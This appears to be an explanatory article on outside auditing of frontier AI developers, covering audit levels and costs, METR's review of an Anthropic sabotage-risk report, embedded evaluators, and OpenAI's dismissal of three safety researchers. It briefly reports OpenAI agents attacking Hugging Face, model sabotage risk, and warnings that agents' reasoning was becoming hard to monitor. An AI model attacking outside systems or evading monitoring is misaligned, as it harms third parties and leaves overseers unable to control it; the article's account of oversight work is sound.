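The evidence at each level supports a different statement. At the first level, an auditor might say that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model can reliably help with new cyberattacks. At the second, the auditor might say that it repeated the company's tests, got the same results, and confirmed that the company had followed its own rules for the release. A customer who hears only that the model "passed an outside audit" cannot tell which statement the auditor made.

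The first two levels assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor. Ordinary financial audits have a similar weakness and a poor record of catching deliberate fraud. From the third level up, auditors look for deception, and their funding must not come from the company they audit.

The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In Gujarat, a price below the cost of the measurements was a sign that auditors were not doing the work. A customer could likewise be suspicious of a $30,000 price for a broad audit of an advanced model.

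In January 2026 only the first level was in use, and only in a few cases. The paper recommends it as the minimum for developers of the most advanced models, and the second level as the next goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, the second level might be ready by mid-2026 and the other two during 2027, if developers and funders invested heavily. These dates are more hopes than forecasts, since the paper also calls the fourth level infeasible with the technology available when it was written.

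METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carried out one of the first audits that the paper places at the lowest level. It reviewed an Anthropic report that assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. METR read an unredacted version of one of the safety documents, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

Anthropic's current policy requires such a review only in a few narrow cases, so whether one happens usually depends on the company's goodwill. A reviewer who only reads the company's report also relies on the company's tests, whereas an auditor at the second level would repeat some of them.

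After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Such access is unusual, and the records can reveal what agents did when nobody was testing them, which a list of questions cannot. METR took no payment for the review, so it did not risk losing a fee. But it depended on OpenAI for the records and will need the company's consent to see such records again.

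### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The plan is to embed evaluators in the company, where they could follow internal systems and decisions as these develop, instead of testing a finished model for a few days.

Embedded evaluators would see far more, but they may grow closer to the people they judge. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment is some evidence against this view, because the same auditors became more honest when the rules changed. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, and an embedded evaluator might share an office with the safety team for months.

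A pledge to embed evaluators leaves most of the contract terms open, including who picks the evaluators, who pays them and whether they can publish without permission. OpenAI had not finished negotiating these terms four weeks after Altman's promise. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

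### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI made that statement during a dispute about contact with evaluators. Around the start of October, it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it did so only in conversation and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's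 intellectual property.

OpenAI denies that its dismissal of three safety researchers had anything to do with their raising safety concerns. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their open letter. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal about confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further than that.

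Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three researchers shared, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers have an interest in their own version being believed, and KJZZ reports that none of them responded to interview requests. OpenAI says it accepts the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers, so the two sides agree on more than the dispute might suggest.

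The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever account is true. An evaluator inside a company learns much from talking with staff, and employees who don't know what they may say will say less. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues were already afraid to speak. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends written agreements that define what auditors may examine and how they may use it, with an independent mediator to settle disagreements quickly. Such an agreement could also list what employees may tell an evaluator without asking first, which would protect both the company's secrets and the employees.
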